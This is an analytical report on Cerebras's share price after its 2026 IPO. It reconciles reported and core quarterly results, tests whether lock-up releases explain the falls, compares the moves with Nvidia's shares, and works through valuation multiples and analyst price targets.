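Cerebras reported results three times between its IPO and December. The growth rates compare each quarter with the same quarter of 2025.

| | 23 June (first quarter) | 12 August (second quarter) | 12 November (third quarter) |
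|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $193.4 million | $180.1 million | $210.8 million |
| Growth | 94% | 74% | 55% |
| Core revenue | $191.3 million | $209.9 million | $230.9 million |
| Growth | 92% | 103% | 70% |
| Reported gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Core operating margin | −2% | −16% | −14% |
| Loss per share | $0.22 | $2.98 | $0.67 |
| Core revenue forecast for next quarter | about $194 million | $214–216 million | $310–330 million |
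| Core revenue forecast for 2026 | $855–865 million | $880–890 million | $940–960 million |

The June results looked strong, but the shares fell afterwards (Wheatley, *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report*, 2026). They closed at $234.84 on 18 June (MarketBeat, *Cerebras Systems (CBRS) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, 2026) and ended the month 6% lower.

Cerebras's forecast is the most likely reason for the share price move. The company expected second-quarter core revenue of about $194 million, up 88% from a year earlier but only 1% from the first quarter. It also expected core gross margin to fall from 47% to between 36% and 38%, and core operating loss to widen from 2% of revenue to about 31%. It forecast full-year growth of 69%, down from 76% in 2025.

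The forecast of 69% revenue growth for the first year was too low to justify the share price. At $234.84 a share, the fully diluted valuation was about $72 billion. On the base-case assumptions used for the first close (a 15% yearly return and a later multiple of 20), revenue would have to grow by 70% a year for five years to support that valuation. Growth nearly always slows over time, so it would have to start above 70% to average that rate.

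Expectations were even higher before the August results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CBRS Archives* lists a share price of $262.06 on 12 August, up 32% from the end of July. Cerebras reported its results after the market closed that day, and the price fell sharply, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026). By the end of the month, the shares were 30% below their 12 August price and just below the offer price.

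Two of the headline numbers were poor, but neither was a good measure of demand. Reported revenue was 7% lower than in the first quarter, after customer warrants reduced it by $44.3 million. Stock pay made up $377.0 million of the $450.5 million net loss. Much of that pay was for awards that staff had earned in earlier years, but Cerebras could record the cost only once it had gone public.

The forecast was again the more serious problem. Cerebras raised the midpoint of its full-year forecast by $25 million, but about $16 million of that came from beating its second-quarter forecast. So the revenue it expected in the second half rose 2%, from about $475 million to about $484 million. It also expected core revenue to grow only 2% from the second quarter to the third.

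The plan to more than triple revenue in 2027 made the long-term outlook much better than these figures suggested. But investors had to trust that growth would suddenly speed up, first in the fourth quarter and then far more in 2027. After the shares rose 32% in less than two weeks, many had probably hoped for earlier proof.

With its November results, Cerebras forecast core revenue of $310 million to $330 million for the fourth quarter, about 39% more than in the third. Analysts had expected $271.2 million, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Cerebras also raised the midpoint of its full-year forecast by $65 million. About three-quarters of that increase was for the fourth quarter, while only about a third of the August increase had been for future quarters.

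The shares rose almost 18% in late trading, Wheatley reported. Most of that gain disappeared quickly if InTickers' price of $108.72 is right.

At the midpoint of the November forecast, core revenue in 2026 would be 86% higher than total revenue in 2025. If core revenue then tripled, it would reach about $2.85 billion in 2027. Cerebras was growing faster than the 80% a year that the base case required at the first closing price, so slow growth in 2026 can't explain why its shares had lost two-thirds of their value. Investors had either become less confident about later years or decided to pay less for the same growth.

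### Reported and core results in the third quarter

News outlets disagreed on whether Cerebras beat or missed analysts' revenue forecast in November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) compared reported revenue of $210.8 million with the forecast of $214.7 million and called it a narrow miss. Wheatley compared core revenue of $230.9 million with the same forecast and called it a comfortable beat.

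Wheatley's comparison is the right one because the analysts' number falls within the range Cerebras had forecast for core revenue, $214 million to $216 million.

The table reconciles the two sets of results. The data center costs and the reported operating loss are calculated from the other published figures.

| | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | $210.8 million | $224.0 million |
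| Stock pay | | −$155.1 million |
| Warrant cost deducted from revenue | +$36.4 million | −$36.4 million |
| Data center costs passed on to customers | −$16.3 million | about zero |
| Core | $230.9 million | $32.5 million |

The reported loss of $0.67 a share includes stock pay and warrant costs. Wheatley must be mistaken in describing it as a loss before those costs. 24/7 Wall St. calculated that the loss was 372% worse than the $0.14 analysts had expected, but the analysts' forecast almost certainly excluded both costs.

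A loss of $0.67 a share on roughly 238 million shares is a net loss of about $159 million. Adding back stock pay and warrant costs would turn it into a profit of roughly $32 million, or $0.14 a share. The business still lost money on the core measure, so the profit must have come from other income, probably interest on the cash from the IPO.

The core figures are a better measure of growth, but they overstate profit because they exclude stock pay. Stock pay was $9.6 million in the first quarter and $155.1 million in the third, when there was no longer a large one-time charge from the IPO. The third-quarter amount equaled 67% of core revenue. Other shareholders bear this cost, as they do with the customer warrants.

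### Whether the lock-up releases caused the falls

Cerebras did not hold back every existing share for the usual 180 days. It released some earlier, in stages, as Cerebras' *Investor FAQs* explain. The prospectus set out 11 triggers:

- Employees below executive level could sell up to 2.5 million shares on the first morning.
- More shares became available after the first-quarter results in June and the second-quarter results in August.
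- Further releases followed on dates two weeks apart, starting in late August.
- The standard 180 days ended around 9 November.

Altogether, 78% of the outstanding shares, or about 168 million, could become available for sale within the six months. That is nearly five times as many as the IPO sold. At the average volume in the three months to early November, that many shares would change hands in about 20 trading days.

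Insiders owned some of these shares. Cerebras' *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on the first day of trading, registered 6.8 million shares for resale by current and former directors, officers and staff. These sales were subject to the lock-up and to limits on how much each person could sell in three months.

If the releases drove the price down, it should have fallen most when many new shares became available. The table assumes that the two-week schedule ran until November.

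| Period | Main releases | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May to 18 June | Employee shares on the first morning | −25% |
| 18 to 30 June | After first-quarter results | −6% |
| 12 to 31 August | After second-quarter results, then the first scheduled date | −30% |
| September | Two scheduled dates | −4% |
| October | Two scheduled dates | −39% |
| 6 to 11 November | End of the 180 days | +13% |

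The falls in the share price correspond poorly to the dates when restrictions on selling shares ended. The shares lost a quarter of their value before the first large release. September and October each had two scheduled release dates, but the price barely moved in September and collapsed in October. It then rose when the last restrictions ended. The August fall matches the release schedule more closely, but it also followed a disappointing forecast, and the two effects are hard to separate.

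This test can't rule out an effect, because investors knew the lock-up schedule in advance. Buyers who expect 168 million more shares may lower their offers long before those shares reach the market, and some holders may wait weeks before they sell. The steady decline from May to September could partly reflect this. But the typical lock-up effect of about 1.5% that Field and Hanka found is far smaller than a loss of 39% in one month.

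Disclosed insider selling was also modest. Equibles counted net sales of $259.2 million by five insiders in the 90 days to early November. At $150 a share, that would be about 1.7 million shares, less than one day's trading. Venture capital funds held far more shares, and the Equibles figure may miss much of what they sold or distributed to their own investors.

The releases may also have mattered by giving short sellers more shares to borrow. By early November, short sellers had borrowed and sold 19.9 million shares, 5.7 million more than a month earlier. Edward Miller's theory predicts such an increase when more shares can be borrowed.

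The staged schedule helped employees who sold early. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* called the fall in the share price bad news for staff who had kept their shares. An employee who sold at the end of June received $221 a share. A standard lock-up would have made them wait until 9 November, when the price was roughly $90 to $102.

### How other AI chip shares did

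Cerebras shares lost 44% between 14 May and 7 October, while the S&P 500 gained about 4%, judging by Equibles' figures for a fund that tracks the index. Nvidia shares did not peak until October, so a general fall in AI chip shares can't explain Cerebras's losses before then.

Cerebras's shares fell 10% on 15 May, their second day of trading. 每日经济新闻 reported that AI chip shares fell broadly that morning, with Intel down more than 5%, so Cerebras's drop was at least partly due to an industry-wide decline.

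From October, the causes are harder to tell apart. EconoTimes reported that on 11 November Nvidia was about 29% below its October peak, having fallen 6.9% since 6 November, so it must have been about 24% below the peak on 6 November. Cerebras had lost about 48% since 7 October.

The share price of a young company with few customers usually moves more than that of an established one. If Cerebras shares normally moved one and a half times as much as Nvidia's, a 24% fall in Nvidia would correspond to a 36% fall in Cerebras, three-quarters of the actual decline. If they moved only as much as Nvidia's, it would account for half. Cerebras has not traded long enough to show which assumption is closer.

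Cerebras published no results or new forecasts in October, and its best-known news that month, the Oracle agreement, was good. This makes an industry-wide cause for the fall more likely. The additional shares for sale and the increase in short selling may have made it worse. The broader market hardly fell, with the S&P 500 fund losing 1.3% in the 20 trading days to 4 November.

The elections explain little of the October fall. Cerebras shares had dropped to about $98 before 4 November, when they lost another 6.1% during a sell-off in technology shares that The Information linked to the election results.

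Two later moves clearly came from company news or from buyers returning to Cerebras in particular. The shares gained 12.7% between 6 and 11 November while Nvidia fell. On 1 December they rose about 26%, compared with around 3% for Nvidia.

The December rise followed an agreement that NVIDIA (2026) and Cerebras announced that day. The agreement divides the work between Nvidia's GPUs and Cerebras's machines, much as the system planned with AMD would. The companies expected to offer the service through Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year, and Inquisitr reported that they had already begun installing the first joint systems in customers' data centers.

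News of a partnership with Nvidia raised Cerebras's market value by more than $6 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026), a Reuters report. The companies gave no financial terms. Cerebras would need about $760 million of extra revenue in 2027 to be worth $6.5 billion more at the multiple of 2027 revenue it traded on the day before the rise. The agreement is unlikely to bring in that much in 2027.

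Part of the rise makes sense even if the partnership with Nvidia brings Cerebras no new revenue. Investors had worried that Nvidia would build a faster system of its own and push Cerebras out of the market. The partnership makes that less likely, which raises the value of the sales Cerebras already expects. But Nvidia could still compete with Cerebras later, and the announcement didn't say how the companies would share the income.

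*Cerebras-Aktie* (2026), published the next morning, still reported a double-digit rise, so the shares must have closed on 1 December at about $110 or higher, but below the offer price.

### The valuation at the December price

Reuters put Cerebras's market value at $24.19 billion before the December rise, which implies about 243 million outstanding shares, up from 215.1 million after the IPO. The underwriters' option and the Class N shares account for 8.2 million of the increase. Most of the rest probably came from staff options and awards and from customer warrants.

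Most of the new shares were already in the fully diluted count. Adding the underwriters' 4.5 million shares raises that count from 305.0 million to 309.5 million. That total leaves out any awards Cerebras has granted since the IPO, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

Trailing revenue in the table is reported revenue, $756 million for the twelve months to September. The 2026 multiple for May uses Barchart's revenue forecast of $900 million. The 2026 multiples for later dates use $950 million, the midpoint of Cerebras's own forecast. The 2027 multiples are based on revenue tripling.

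| | 14 May, close | 30 November, close | 1 December, morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $311.07 | $99.56 | $126.11 |
| Market value, outstanding shares | $66.9 billion | $24.2 billion | $30.6 billion |
| Market value, fully diluted | $94.9 billion | $30.8 billion | $39.0 billion |
| Trailing multiple, outstanding shares | 131 | 32 | 41 |
| Trailing multiple, fully diluted | 186 | 41 | 52 |
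| 2026 multiple, outstanding shares | 74 | 25 | 32 |
| 2026 multiple, fully diluted | 105 | 32 | 41 |
| 2027 multiple, outstanding shares | | 8 | 11 |
| 2027 multiple, fully diluted | | 11 | 14 |

The trailing multiple fell because the share price dropped and revenue grew. If the share price had stayed at $311.07, revenue growth alone would have lowered the fully diluted multiple from 186 to about 127. The fall in the price to $126.11 lowered it further, to 52. In proportional terms, the lower price accounted for roughly 70% of the decline in the multiple and higher revenue for the other 30%.

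The forward multiple for 2026 fell almost entirely because the share price fell. The revenue forecast was only about 6% higher than Barchart's May forecast, while the market value based on outstanding shares had more than halved.

Cerebras's share price fell by 59% between its first close and 1 December. The company's market value fell less, by 54%, because the number of outstanding shares rose by 13%.

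Cerebras also needs much less growth to justify the lower price. On the same base-case assumptions, a buyer at $126.11 needs the company's revenue to reach about $3.9 billion in five years. Revenue would have to grow 33% a year from the $950 million forecast for 2026, compared with the 80% a year that buyers at the first close needed. If investors will pay only 10 times revenue in five years, the required growth is 53% a year.

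If revenue triples to $2.85 billion in 2027, it would then have to grow by only about 8% a year to reach $3.9 billion. This suggests that investors doubt the plan for 2027, or expect much lower multiples or profit margins afterwards. It doesn't prove that the shares are cheap, because few investors would pay 20 times revenue for a company growing that slowly.

### What analysts expect

The 13 analysts in the data Reuters used rated the shares a "buy" on average, and their median price target was $207. That was 12% above the offer price, 64% above the price on the morning of 1 December and more than twice the closing price on 30 November.

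At the $207 target, the outstanding shares would be worth about $50 billion, or 18 times revenue of $2.85 billion (22 times on a fully diluted basis). To reach it, Cerebras would have to nearly triple its revenue, and investors would have to keep paying a high price for further growth. Analysts tend to cut their targets more slowly than share prices fall, so the gap between the target and the share price may close partly because analysts lower their targets.

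Tom O'Malley of Barclays, one of the optimists, wrote that the Nvidia agreement further disproved the view that Cerebras's product was "a flash in the pan" or had flawed technology, and that it would give Cerebras access to more customers. The first point is persuasive, since Nvidia had little reason to link its own systems to a chip that didn't work well, but it is much less certain how many customers will follow.

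The data firm GuruFocus, which Inquisitr cited, called the valuation rich at about 32 times 2026 revenue. It accepted that the agreement confirmed the technology's value but noted that the agreement had not yet produced revenue. InTickers rated the shares a "sell" in November at $108.72. Equibles rated them a "strong sell" at $91.85, but its score relies heavily on recent price movements, so it mostly reflects the fall in the shares.

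Reuters also reported price-earnings ratios based on profits that analysts expect over the next 12 months.

| Company | Share price divided by expected profit per share |
|---|---|
| Cerebras | 53.5 |
| Intel | 34.1 |
| AMD | 25.2 |
| Nvidia | 9.8 |

Cerebras had no adjusted profit in May, so this ratio could not be calculated then. It is now more than five times Nvidia's. The gap is close to the one between their revenue multiples at the first close, because both stocks have become much cheaper since.

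The ratio for Cerebras is less reliable than the others. At the 30 November close, it implies an expected profit of about $1.86 a share, or roughly $450 million in total. Analysts appear to leave stock pay out of that figure, as Cerebras does in its core results. At the third-quarter rate, stock pay would cost about $620 million a year, more than the expected profit.
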